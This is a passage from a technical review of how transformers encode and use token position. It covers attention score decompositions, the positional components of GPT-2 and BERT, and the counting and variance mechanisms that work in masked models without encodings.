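Aitken and colleagues describe the task as identical to one-to-one translation except for the order, which suggests that its sequences also vary in length. They don't discuss the problem this creates for the flipped curve. At step 2 the network has to attend to the second-to-last word. With 17 input words, position 16 must get more weight than position 17, but with 18 words, position 17 must get more than position 16. The attention-only decoder can't distinguish these cases, because its state depends only on the step number and the previous output word. Adding a word at position 18 also doesn't change the ratio between the weights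 of positions 16 and 17. A flipped curve can therefore solve the task exactly only if all sequences have the same length. Aitken and colleagues give no accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how well the network performs with the flipped curve.

### How the balance changes with the task

A purely positional score produces the same attention weights for every input of a given length, so it can work well only if the right weights are similar from one input to the next. Aitken and colleagues state that, in general, the better the average attention matrix approximates the matrix of a randomly chosen input, the larger the role of the positional components. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how much a word's variance drops after subtracting the positional component.

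| Task | Attention required | Role of μᴰ_s · μᴱ_t | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | same position | nearly the whole score | nearly all |
| Reversal | mirrored position | as in one-to-one | not reported |
| Sorting | depends on the letters | negligible | not reported |
| Extended SCAN | close to the same position | over 77% of the score | 95% |
| English to French | roughly the same position, with varying shifts | no term dominates | 25% |

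To get the 77%, Aitken and colleagues took each of the largest alignment scores and divided the absolute value of each term by the sum of the absolute values of all nine. This measures how large a term is, but not how much it affects attention, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the scores at one step. Suppose position contributes 10 to the scores of two input words, while content contributes 1 to the first and −1 to the second. Position then supplies 91% of the larger score, yet by itself it would give both words a weight of 0.5. The actual weights, 0.88 and 0.12, differ only because of content. A better measure would compare how much each term varies across input positions. The matching curves make it unlikely that the positional term on extended SCAN is mostly constant across those positions, but the percentage doesn't rule it out.

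In sorting, the largest term was the product of the decoder's remainder and the encoder's content, Δhᴰ_s · χᴱ_x. Aitken and colleagues don't say which architecture produced this result, and its interpretation depends on the architecture. The decoder's remainder could contain a memory of the letters already written if the network was recurrent, but only an interaction between the step number and the previous letter if it was the attention-only network.

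More recent work confirms that a transformer can sort by content. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with a causal mask and no positional encoding to sort lists, usually of 16 different integers. Each model learned one of two solutions, depending on its initial weights. In one, only the first attention layer matters. From the number it has just written, the model attends most strongly to the next larger number in the list, wherever that is, and less strongly to other larger numbers. In the other, the second layer picks out the correct number about 99.5% of the time, and the first layer about 86%. Gatmiry and colleagues left out positional encodings partly because preliminary runs with them had produced more complicated algorithms.

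Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found another division by value in a one-layer model, where different attention heads handle different ranges of numbers.

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* that the amount of training data can also shift the balance. They mathematically analysed a single attention layer whose input at each place is a random word vector plus a fixed position vector. Its target output mixes the words partly by position and partly by content. The solution with the lowest training loss relies on either position or content, and it switches abruptly from position to content as the number of training examples per embedding dimension grows. They derived this result for very large dimensions, and training may not find the lowest-loss solution.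 Still, the result suggests that the shares in the table could depend on how long each network trained and on how much data, neither of which Aitken and colleagues varied.

### How "twice" redirects attention

On extended SCAN, the attention-only network gets at least 98% of the words right, and its alignment scores are close to the top row of the nine terms:

a_st ≈ μᴰ_s · μᴱ_t + μᴰ_s · χᴱ_x + μᴰ_s · Δhᴱ_t

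These three terms make up over 87% of the largest scores. The decoder still contributes little more than its position, but the word at each encoder position can now raise or lower the score.

The input "run twice", whose output is RUN RUN, shows why this is necessary. At step 2 the positional term favours position 2, which holds "twice". Without recurrence, the encoder state there is the same whether the previous word was "run" or "jump", so it can't supply the second RUN and the decoder must attend to "run" again. The recurrent version of the network carries the verb forward in its memory instead.

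The content component and remainder of "twice" together have a negative dot product with the decoder's positional component. This lowers the score of the position that holds "twice", so the decoder attends most to the previous position, which the network has learned to give the second-largest positional score.

Suppose the positional scores at step 2 are 3 for "run", 4 for "twice" and 2 for the full stop after it. These scores alone would give attention weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the content of "twice" subtracts 3 from its score, the scores become 3, 1 and 2, and the weights become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The context vector now consists mostly of the encoder state for "run", whose content component aligns with the readout for RUN.

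The preference for the previous position over the next one has to come from training. The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, so the raw encoding would give both neighbours the same score. But the encoder and decoder have separate weights, which can make the score fall off faster on one side than the other.

Softmax exponentiates each score, and e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, so adding a content term to a score multiplies the corresponding weight by a content factor before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the factor for "twice" is e^(−3), or about 0.05. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this factorization to describe attention heads in a transformer whose keys are approximately position plus content. Each head has a positional kernel, the weights it would give if only position mattered,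 and each token's content scales that token's weight in the kernel up or down.

*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar combination in a small transformer that processes sequences of 0s and 1s. Neighbouring positions have similar learned position vectors, so they contribute similarly to attention. Much of the remaining variation depends on whether the token is 0 or 1.

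### Why "left" needs the remainder

The word "and" never produces an output, and its content lowers its score, as the content of "twice" does. "Left" is more complicated because in "run left", which becomes LTURN RUN, the decoder must attend to the second word, "left", at its first step and to the first word, "run", at its second. Aitken and colleagues found that the contribution of "left" to the score is negative when the word is at the decoder's current position, but higher when it is further ahead.

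A fixed content component can't produce this behaviour. Write P(k) for the positional score at a distance of k positions from the decoder's step, and let R and L be fixed amounts that the contents of "run" and "left" add at that step. If "run" is at the decoder's own position and "left" is one ahead, "left" must win:

P(1) + L > P(0) + R

If "left" is at the decoder's own position and "run" is one behind, "run" must win:

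P(−1) + R > P(0) + L

Adding the two inequalities gives P(1) + P(−1) > 2P(0). This is impossible if the positional score peaks at the decoder's own position, so no choice of R and L satisfies both.

The contribution of "left" must therefore depend on its position. The content component χᴱ_left is the same at every position, so the dependence comes from the remainder, even though the remainder is small in this network. The decoder could also use its previous output, because a verb always follows LTURN, but terms with decoder content are small on this task.

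*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) splits each representation into two parts, content and position. It concludes that with an added encoding, content can interact with relative position only through the products of one word's position and another's content. The argument about "left" shows a limit of that two-part description. The product μᴰ_s · χᴱ_left depends on the decoder's step and the word's identity, but not on the distance between the step and the word's position. A non-linear encoder can supply the dependence on distance by letting word and position interact before attention.

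After each "and", the matching input word is also one place further ahead of the output. The attention-only decoder can't count how often "and" has occurred, so its positional term can only follow the average shift. Aitken and colleagues calculated this average in the training data and found that the peak of μᴰ_s · μᴱ_t follows it well. The peak also becomes broader at later steps, where the shift varies more between inputs. A broader peak leaves smaller differences between neighbouring positions, so content can change the order of their scores more easily.

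### From English to French

Translation also requires shifts, and these are less predictable. French sentences in the training data are about 20% longer than their English counterparts, so the positional peak gradually falls behind the decoder. At step 12, the matching English word is on average around position 10. In any particular sentence it can be elsewhere, because some English words become several French ones and word order can change, as when "green field" becomes "champ vert". The positional curves of encoder and decoder still resemble each other, but the attention they would produce alone is clearly diagonal only near the start of the sentence, before differences in length and order accumulate.

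The dictionary holds up better than the positional rule. The readouts for common French words have their largest dot products with the content components of the matching English words. "La", "le" and "les", for example, all align best with "the". Which of the three is correct depends on the following noun, and the encoder state for "the" contains no information about that noun. The network has to get that information by spreading attention over several words or from the decoder's previous output.

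None of the nine terms dominates here, so the decomposition explains much less than it did in the synthetic tasks. Because Aitken and colleagues report no measure of translation quality, it is also hard to say whether a network that translates well would attend with this mixture of terms or whether the mixture reflects the limits of having only one attention step.

### What the small network leaves out

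The attention-only network has one attention head, and its sequences contain at most about 20 words. It also lacks self-attention, so the positions in a sequence cannot exchange information and the encoder remainders contain no context. The argument that the behaviour of "left" comes from an interaction between word and position would not apply to a transformer, because a transformer's state at "left" could also encode that the previous word was "run".

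The network also has no residual connections, so the position vector reaches the attention step only through F, whereas a transformer's residual stream carries a copy of it to every later layer. Aitken and colleagues suggest applying the nine-term expansion to each head separately. Their results with learned query and key matrices make this plausible, but they tested those matrices with only one head and one attention step. Later studies of small models have included more of the full architecture. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), for example, criticises earlier work for relying on over-simplified models and traces the complete circuit that a compact transformer uses to solve a compositional task.

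## What do positional components look like in transformers with added encodings?

In full-size transformers that add a position vector to their input, the positional components trace a smooth curve, much as they do in the small translation network. They also lie nearly perpendicular to the directions that distinguish one text from another. Most of the measurements come from Song and Zhong, who applied their averaging method to every layer of several pretrained language models.

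### Size, rank and angle

GPT-2 and BERT are 12-layer language models whose hidden states have 768 entries. Both add a learned vector for each position to the word embeddings, but only GPT-2 has a causal mask. For comparison, Song and Zhong included two models that don't add a position vector, BLOOM (which uses ALiBi) and Llama 2 (which uses rotary encoding). They ran 6,400 sequences through each model, mostly windows of 512 tokens from web pages, Wikipedia or computer code. They left out the first token of each sequence because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

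They report three main quantities for the positional components, averaged over layers. The rank estimate counts the directions along which the components vary by more than noise would explain. The relative norm is ‖P‖/‖M‖, where P contains the positional components and M the hidden states minus their overall mean. Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, which measures how far a set of vectors extends along its strongest direction. The last column gives the cosine between positional components and sequence averages, which is near 0 when the two are almost perpendicular.

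| Model and text | Position added to input? | Rank estimate | Relative norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web pages | yes | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT, web pages | yes | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, web pages | no | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, web pages | no | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | no | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The rank estimates are similar, but the relative norm is far larger in the two models with an added encoding. In GPT-2 it is 1.00 at the input, stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12. BLOOM and Llama 2 start at 0.01 and 0.04, so their positional components must arise inside the network.

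A relative norm near 1 also means that position is largely separate from other information along the strongest positional direction. The deviations from the position means average to zero at every position, so the variance along any direction is the positional variance plus the variance of everything else. At a relative norm of 0.98, at most 4% of the variance along the strongest positional direction can come from anything other than position. Through most of GPT-2's layers, one direction therefore varies almost entirely with position.

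BLOOM's input hidden states contain only word embeddings, so their averages can differ between positions only because of word frequencies or sampling error. BLOOM's low starting value indicates that both effects are small in text cut into windows like these, at least compared with the positional signal in GPT-2.

### A smooth curve in few directions

Song and Zhong plotted the positional components of each layer along their two strongest directions. In GPT-2, successive positions form a continuous spiral. At the input, the spiral is the shape of the learned position vectors themselves, because adding an average word embedding only shifts them. The vectors for positions 7 and 8 are separate trainable parameters, and nothing in the architecture requires them to be similar, so the spiral must come from training.

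The rank estimate of 11 overstates this curve's complexity because it counts weak directions as much as strong ones. The stable rank gives weak directions less weight. It is the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so two equally strong directions give a stable rank of 2. GPT-2's position vectors have a stable rank of 2.05, and the value stays between about 1.9 and 2.2 until the last layer.

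The learned curve also differs from the sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues. The sinusoidal encoding includes many high-frequency sine-cosine pairs, so the similarity between two positions drops sharply as soon as they differ, whereas in GPT-2 it falls gradually with distance.

Song and Zhong argue that this gradual change explains the low rank. Let G be the matrix of cosines between the positional components of T positions, so that G_(t,u) compares positions t and u. To measure how abruptly G changes, they compare neighbouring entries:

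ΔG_(t,u) = T² (G_(t,u) − G_(t−1,u) − G_(t,u−1) + G_(t−1,u−1))

The factor T² makes this approximately a derivative when position runs from 0 to 1 along the sequence. They apply the operation m times, after extending G with mirror images of itself to reduce jumps at its edges. Calling the extended matrix G̃, they prove that for any k up to T and any m there is a k × k matrix B with

(1/T) ‖G − F_k B (F_k B)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)^m · max |Δ^m G̃|

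The k columns of F_k are slow cosine waves over the sequence, and the fastest completes about k/2 cycles. The left side is the error from rebuilding G with only these waves. If G is smooth, the maximum on the right is moderate, and the error shrinks as k grows. So a smooth set of positional components must be close to a mixture of a few slow waves, which gives it a low rank.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the positional components make exactly one turn around a circle, so that G_(t,u) = cos(2π(t − u)/T). This matrix has rank 2, but with m = 1 the right side of the bound is about 30/k. Since (1/T)‖G‖ is never greater than 1, the bound gives no information until k exceeds about 30. Larger values of m don't help, because the mirror images meet at a kink.

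The measured concentration in low frequencies is much stronger than this. Song and Zhong decomposed GPT-2's matrix of dot products between positional components into waves along both dimensions. The three lowest frequencies in each accounted for 95.4% of the squared coefficients, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. For the normalised matrix G, the ten lowest still accounted for 99.5% when they gave GPT-2 computer code.

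The theorem also makes the spiral less remarkable. Plotting one slow wave against another always gives an arc, a loop or a similar curve, so principal component analysis will produce one for almost any set of vectors that changes smoothly. The smoothness of the positional components still needs an explanation.

### More than a copy of the input vector

Song and Zhong argue that the original position vector remaining unchanged in the residual stream does not fully explain why the curve looks similar at every layer. When they gave GPT-2 random tokens, the average hidden state was 11 times as long after the first layer as at the input, and 110 times as long after the last. The cosine between the input and any later layer was close to 0.

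These numbers alone don't show whether the layers add positional information or only copy what was in the input. If the first layer added a perpendicular vector and left the input intact, the result could be 11 times as long as the input and have a cosine of only 0.09 with it. The extra length could also come from a constant that every hidden state shares, which the decomposition removes. The plots are better evidence. Song and Zhong had to rescale the axes because the positional components themselves grow dramatically from layer to layer. A copied vector would keep its size, so later layers must add positional information.

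The original vector can still matter in later layers. *Deconstructing Positional Information* reports an ablation in six-layer transformers that had to classify the distance between two marked words. In a model with an added encoding, subtracting the position vectors from the hidden states reduced accuracy more than subtracting random vectors of the same length, at every layer. When the model also had rotary encoding, the difference disappeared after layer 2. The added vectors therefore remain useful throughout a small network that has no other positional encoding, but the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-2 relies on them.

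### Where smoothness breaks down

Text may favour smooth positional components because exact position seldom matters in it. For example, moving a sentence one token to the right rarely changes what should follow. Exact position matters more in arithmetic, where using a digit from the wrong position usually gives the wrong answer.

Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to complete sums of five- to ten-digit numbers, character by character, and it got more than 99% of them right. However, its positional components changed abruptly between neighbouring positions, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the squared coefficients. Its accuracy fell to 33% on one-digit numbers and 8% to 11% on two- to four-digit numbers. A version with rotary encoding had similarly abrupt components and an accuracy of 13% to 39% on these shorter numbers.

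They suspect that the lack of smoothness is an intrinsic bottleneck for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show this, because both versions were abrupt and both failed, so there was no smooth model to compare them with. Word frequencies may also contribute to the jumps, because a plus sign can't appear until after the first number, which has at least five digits.

Cirrincione asks what training should do to learned position vectors in general. His Positional Separation Theorem treats the loss as a function of the position vectors alone, with all other weights fixed. It assumes that the loss is differentiable and grows without limit as the vectors grow, which a penalty on large weights would ensure. It also has three conditions:

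- The average word embedding differs between any two positions.
- Swapping any two positions increases the expected loss.
- The attention weights do not erase the difference between the average embeddings.

Under these conditions, every set of position vectors with the lowest possible loss gives each position a different vector. In outline, the proof shows that if two positions shared a vector, moving the copies slightly apart in opposite directions would lower the loss.

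This conclusion is modest and depends heavily on the second condition. In a sentence classifier without a mask, two positions with the same vector are interchangeable, so swapping them could not increase the loss. The theorem also doesn't imply that neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and ordinary training may not reach the lowest possible loss.

Cirrincione's experiment provides little support, because random vectors already satisfy the conclusion. He trained one BERT from random weights and fine-tuned a pretrained one to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The smallest distance between any two position vectors started at 0.70 in the first model and 0.35 in the second, and changed by less than 1% in both.

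His Monotonicity Conjecture, which bears more directly on smoothness, is that if word frequencies differ more between distant positions than between near ones, the best position vectors will too. He proves this only for a simplified form of training in which the attention weights barely change. Pretraining does put BERT's position vectors roughly in this order. In the pretrained model, the nearer of two positions had the more distant vector in 25% of comparisons, compared with 48% in the model trained from random weights and 50% expected by chance.

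However, word frequencies explain little of the arrangement. The distances between the pretrained vectors correlated at only 0.17 with differences in word frequency in the film reviews. BERT learned its vectors from other text, which may have lowered the correlation. But the result is more consistent with the vectors reflecting how the model uses position than which words occur where.

Cirrincione also argues that the sinusoidal encoding is nearly optimal when the difference in word frequencies between two positions depends only on how far apart they are. In that case, the vectors that minimize stress, the mismatch between vector distances and word-frequency distances, consist of sine and cosine waves. The sinusoidal encoding nevertheless has a high stress of 272 on the film reviews, mostly because its vectors are long. A sinusoidal vector with 768 entries has a length of about 20, while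 the word-frequency distance is never greater than 1.41, so the stress would be high even if the positions were arranged correctly.

### How close to perpendicular?

Song and Zhong use the term incoherence to mean that the positional components are nearly perpendicular to the sequence averages. GPT-2's cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. They compare this cosine with a value of about 0.1 for random vectors, but they describe their measure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. A cosine of 0.05 is slightly above chance if it is an average, but would be well below chance if it is a maximum. Lehtinen (2026), in *An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers*, gives the average absolute cosine between random vectors with d entries as √(2/(πd)), or about 0.03 for GPT-2. The largest of 10,000 such cosines would be around 0.14.

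Trained hidden states are not random, though, and the two kinds of vector could easily have shared directions. Llama 2's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so the average cosine expected by chance is about 0.01, but the measured values are 0.19 and 0.32. Position and context overlap much less in the models with an added encoding than in Llama 2.

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) seems to contradict this, stating that *Deconstructing Positional Information* proves that standard additive encodings are not orthogonal to word embeddings, so that no division into subspaces can cleanly separate position from content. But the theorems in the main text of *Deconstructing Positional Information* are about how training distributes the processing of position among attention heads. The paper does argue in an appendix that position comes from "manifold embedding rather than subspace decomposition",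 and that position and content are almost impossible to separate.

Exact orthogonality is too much to expect. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word vectors in a 768-dimensional space, and they almost certainly span it. If they do, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so every useful position vector must overlap with some word vectors. The overlap can still be small, so a proof that it isn't zero is consistent with a measured cosine of 0.05. That measurement is also limited because Song and Zhong compared positional components with averages over whole sequences rather than with individual words.

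Lehtinen offers evidence that training favours separating position from content when the model allows it. He trained small transformers on numerical time series, adding a learned vector for each of four signals to a fixed sinusoidal encoding. When he passed the encoding through a learned linear layer first, training rotated it away from the directions of the signals. The average loss over 20 runs fell from 2.155 to 2.114, or about 2%. The four signals occupied only four of the 64 dimensions, which left plenty of room for position, whereas a language model's vocabulary leaves no dimension entirely free.

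### What separation does for attention

Small overlaps matter because attention multiplies hidden states together. If everything except the positional component pos_t goes into a single part c_t, leaving the overall mean aside, the nine terms of the alignment score reduce to four. With W as the product of a head's query and key matrices, including the division by √d_k, the score is

a_tu = pos_tᵀ W pos_u + pos_tᵀ W c_u + c_tᵀ W pos_u + c_tᵀ W c_u

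This expansion holds at every layer, because c_t includes context and any interaction between word and position.

Song and Zhong found that in most of the heads they examined, W has approximately the form

W ≈ V L Vᵀ + D + noise

The columns of V are the strongest positional directions, L is a small matrix that sets how they interact, and D is diagonal. D was removed from W, the rest was rotated to line up with V, and small entries were set to zero. In many GPT-2 heads, the remaining large entries were mostly in a block of about 20 × 20 within the 768 × 768 matrix. If D multiplies every entry by the same number and c_t is perpendicular to the positional directions, the two terms that mix position and content vanish. The low-rank part then adjusts attention based on position, while the diagonal part compares content.

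A head can confuse position with content when their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a head has W = 4uuᵀ + 4vvᵀ, where u is a positional direction and v is a content direction, both of length 1. The head is meant to match position with position and content with content, so a query u and a key v should score 0. If the cosine between u and v is ε, they score 8ε instead. At ε = 0.05 the score is 0.4, which multiplies the attention weight by 1.5 before normalization. At ε = 0.3 the score is 2.4, and the factor is 11.

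Song and Zhong prove a general version. If W is a sum of four matrices, one for each pair of position and content, and each consists of a few products of the corresponding basis vectors with coefficients no greater than 1, then

exp(hᵀ W h′) = (1 + O(ε)) × (product of four exponentials, each with its own matrix)

Here ε is the largest overlap between the two sets of vectors. So when the two sets are nearly perpendicular, one weight matrix can treat the four pairs almost independently. This explains why separation would be useful to a model, but not how training produces it.

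The expansion also helps to interpret individual heads. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head attends to "Curie" and makes it more likely as the next word. In the examples that Song and Zhong show, the content–content term determines this attention, which suggests that the head matches content rather than attending at a fixed distance. The embedding of "Curie" contains no information about the word before it, so an earlier layer must have copied "Marie" into that hidden state. In another of their examples, a head attends to neighbouring tokens and the position–position term dominates. Such a head could do the copying, in which case the complete mechanism uses position in one layer and content in a later one.

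Smoothness helps explain why so many heads attend locally. If the position–position term peaks at a token's own position and changes gradually, nearby tokens also get high scores. Song and Zhong found such a peak for more than 80% of positions in over 43% of GPT-2's heads, after adding the overall mean back to the positional components.

### An encoder with separate streams

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) describes a six-layer encoder whose architecture separates position from meaning. It reserves 48 entries of each hidden state for absolute position and 720 for meaning. These two streams have separate queries, keys and values. The alignment score is the sum of a positional term, a semantic term and a learned bias for relative distance, with no terms that combine position and meaning. The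 streams share the resulting attention weights, but their vectors mix only in the feed-forward network after attention, which reads both streams and writes to each separately. The encoder is trained to predict masked words from the semantic stream alone.

Although the learned position vectors have 48 dimensions, two directions contain 94.1% of their variance. Along each, at least 98% of the signal lies in the four lowest frequencies. The vectors form an even simpler curve than GPT-2's. In an ordinary encoder that adds learned position vectors to its word embeddings, by contrast, the first two directions contain only 23.4% of the variance, and less than 0.2% of the signal along them is at low frequencies.

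Not every added encoding becomes smooth. BERT, which also learns to fill in hidden words without a causal mask, falls in between, with position vectors of stable rank 9.2. An ordinary encoder may need fast waves to distinguish immediate neighbours, whereas the encoder with separate streams can get short distances from its relative bias. Lequeu and colleagues suggest that absolute position can be simple when relative position is also available. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the ordinary encoder lacked both the separate streams and the relative bias.

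The experiment does help explain why positional components shrink in the last layer. With a linear probe, Lequeu and colleagues could predict position from the ordinary encoder almost perfectly in the early layers (R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect) and fairly well in the second-to-last (0.82). In the last layer, R² fell to 0.34 according to their text, or 0.24 according to their table. They then trained a second version of their own encoder that used both streams to make predictions. Its positional stream also lost information, but only in the last layer. At least for encoders, this result supports Song and Zhong's guess that GPT-2's final layer drops position because it is no longer needed for the prediction.

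Using separate streams did not fully separate position from content. A probe could still predict position from the semantic stream, with an R² of 0.44 in the first layer and 0.18 in the last. Information from the words also entered the positional stream, where tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that became more distinct with depth. These clusters did not appear when Lequeu and colleagues gave each stream its own feed-forward network, which prevented the words from influencing the positional stream in that part of the model. Because sentences end at different places in different texts, averaging hidden states by position would largely remove this sentence information from the positional component and leave it in the remainder.

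## How can a transformer know position when no encoding is supplied?

GPT-2's positional components start from vectors that the model adds to its input. A transformer with a causal mask can develop positional components without such vectors, because the mask lets each position attend to a different number of tokens.

A single attention layer can make little use of this difference. Its output at "man" is the same for "dog bites man" and "bites dog man", because "man" attends to the same three embeddings in both. A second layer can distinguish the two because "man" then attends to the first layer's outputs, which depend on word order. The output at "dog", for example, contains only "dog" in "dog bites man" but also contains "bites" in "bites dog man".

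The mask provides no information about position when every token in a text is the same. Softmax weights sum to 1, so each position averages identical vectors and gets the same output. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about models with relative encodings, but it also applies to models with none. The paper changes the mask so that the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1 at early positions, which makes even identical tokens produce different outputs. An ordinary masked transformer needs varied tokens, or a marker at the start of the text, for its outputs to depend on the number of visible tokens.

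### Language models trained without an encoding

Researchers had trained masked transformers without encodings before 2022, for speech recognition among other uses. Haviv and colleagues were the first to probe such models for position. They trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. The largest model reached a perplexity of 13.10 without an encoding, compared with 13.05 with learned position vectors, 12.93 with sinusoids and 12.51 with ALiBi. The gap to ALiBi was 2.21 for models with 125 million parameters and 0.59 for the largest.

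They then trained a small non-linear probe on each layer of the largest model to predict a token's position. The probe did no better than chance at the input. Within four layers it estimated position more accurately than a probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned position vectors. The estimates were more precise near the start of a text than near the end, and got worse again in the final layers of every model.

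To test whether the model uses word order, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured how well the model predicted that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give. The model is clearly sensitive to order. But shuffling usually also puts a different word directly before the target, which would hurt even a model that distinguished the last word but ignored the order of the others. The test also doesn't show how the model obtains positional information.

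### Counting from a marker

The most direct method is to count. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a single layer can do this if every text starts with the same marker. Their construction uses three entries of the hidden state:

- The first entry is 1 for every token.
- The second is 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token.
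- The third is 0 and will hold the result.

One attention head computes its keys from the first entry only, so all keys are identical. Every query then gives equal scores to all the tokens it can see, and at position t each receives the weight 1/t. The head takes its values from the second entry, so only the marker contributes:

output_t = (1/t)(1 + 0 + … + 0) = 1/t

At position t, the head writes 1/t into the third entry, giving 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and so on. The small network after attention can then convert 1/t into t if it has enough units.

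Later layers can use these positions to compute distances. If a query at position t contains the entries (1, −t) and a key at position i contains (i, 1), their dot product is i − t. This lowers the alignment score by 1 for every step between the two tokens, the same kind of penalty that ALiBi builds in.

The proof doesn't show that training produces these weights, and the signal becomes hard to use in long texts. The outputs at positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.5, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only a millionth. In bfloat16, a common number format for training with eight significant binary digits, seven or eight neighbouring positions near 1,000 share the same rounded value of 1/t.

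Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove a related limit in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*. A masked transformer without encodings cannot count modulo any number over texts of unlimited length, however many layers or heads it has, if it calculates with fixed precision and sums its attention terms from left to right. For example, it can't decide whether such a text has an even number of tokens, which would be easy if it could recover every position exactly. The theorem does not rule out exact counting up to a fixed maximum length, and its proof does not carry over to models with position embeddings.

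Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared trained models on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, training examples were up to 20 long and test examples up to 40. Models without an encoding handled the longer examples as well as or better than models with T5's learned relative bias, the best of the encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) instead finds, in both theory and experiment, that added encodings do better than no encoding. It attributes the disagreement partly to the fact that its own models were trained on the added vectors for all positions, while those of Kazemnejad and colleagues were not trained on the vectors for later positions. It also notes that 1/t is a weaker signal than an added encoding can provide.

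There is little evidence that trained models contain the counting head. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns and found that models without an encoding most resembled models with T5's relative bias and least resembled those with sinusoidal or rotary encoding. This suggests that training favours relative distance over absolute position. However, their measure takes the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one shared pattern can make two models look alike.

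### Averages that shrink

Position can also affect hidden states when there is no marker and no training. Suppose a head gives equal weight to t value vectors that are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance s² in every entry. Each entry of the output then has the variance

Var((1/t) Σ_i v_i) = (1/t²) · t s² = s²/t

The vectors partly cancel, so their average tends to be shorter when the head includes more of them. Its length therefore carries information about position. Without a mask, the head averages the same number of vectors at every position, so this difference disappears.

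Chi, Fan and colleagues derived this effect for an untrained transformer in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023). With random initial weights of the usual size, alignment scores typically differ from zero by about 0.09, so attention is almost uniform. For hidden states with 768 entries, their formula gives each entry of the attention output at position t a variance of about 0.094/t.

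In the residual stream, a transformer adds the attention output to the token's own embedding. The embedding's entries have a variance of 0.0004 at every position, but the attention output's share of the total variance falls from nearly all at position 1 to half at about position 236 and less than a third at position 512. Normalising the hidden states fixes their total variance, which could erase a difference in length, but leaves these shares unchanged. Chi and colleagues prove that the variance of an individual entry generally still depends on position after normalisation.

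In one experiment, a small non-linear probe was trained to predict position from frozen, untrained models given random vectors as input. Always guessing the middle of the 512 positions would give an average error of 128. The probe did better, and its accuracy improved with the number of layers. Because a probe can read position from an untrained masked transformer, a probe's success alone is weak evidence that training created a positional signal.

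In a model that Chi and colleagues trained on web text, the variance in the lowest layer still fell with position almost as predicted by the formula, which was proved for random models. Higher layers deviated from the formula. They did not test whether the trained model uses the shrinking variance. Real text also violates the assumption that the vectors are independent, because words repeat and repeated vectors don't cancel.

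The falling variance may explain why the probes of Haviv and colleagues were less precise at late positions. The variance falls by 9% from position 10 to 11, but by only 0.2% from position 500 to 501. The counting head's signal changes by the same percentages, so the probes' loss of precision doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms.

### Neighbours that share most of their inputs

The averages at positions 4 and 5 have four of their vectors in common, so they point in similar directions. To calculate how similar, let the value vectors be perpendicular and of length 1, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions after scaling. Let m_s and m_t be the averages at positions s and t, with s smaller than t. Only the s shared vectors contribute to the dot product:

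m_s · m_t = s · (1/s)(1/t) = 1/t

The two averages have lengths 1/√s and 1/√t. Dividing by both gives

cos(m_s, m_t) = √(s/t)

This is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, and 0.50 for positions 4 and 16. It is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, so neighbouring positions late in the sequence are almost indistinguishable.

Without normalisation, the dot product of m_t with the average at any earlier position is 1/t, because earlier averages share fewer vectors with m_t but are also longer. Once a layer has scaled all states to the same length, the dot product of two states is proportional to their cosine similarity, which is larger for nearer positions. An attention head could then favour recent tokens without any positional encoding.

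Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed this similarity as a source of positional information. They trained six-layer models on four tasks with strings of digits: addition, reversal, finding the first occurrence of a digit and identifying how a string had been reordered. To measure the pattern, they looked from each position at all pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar hidden state. Random vectors give a score of about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. They calculated a similar score for the variance. Averaged over the four tasks, the trained models had these scores:

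| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

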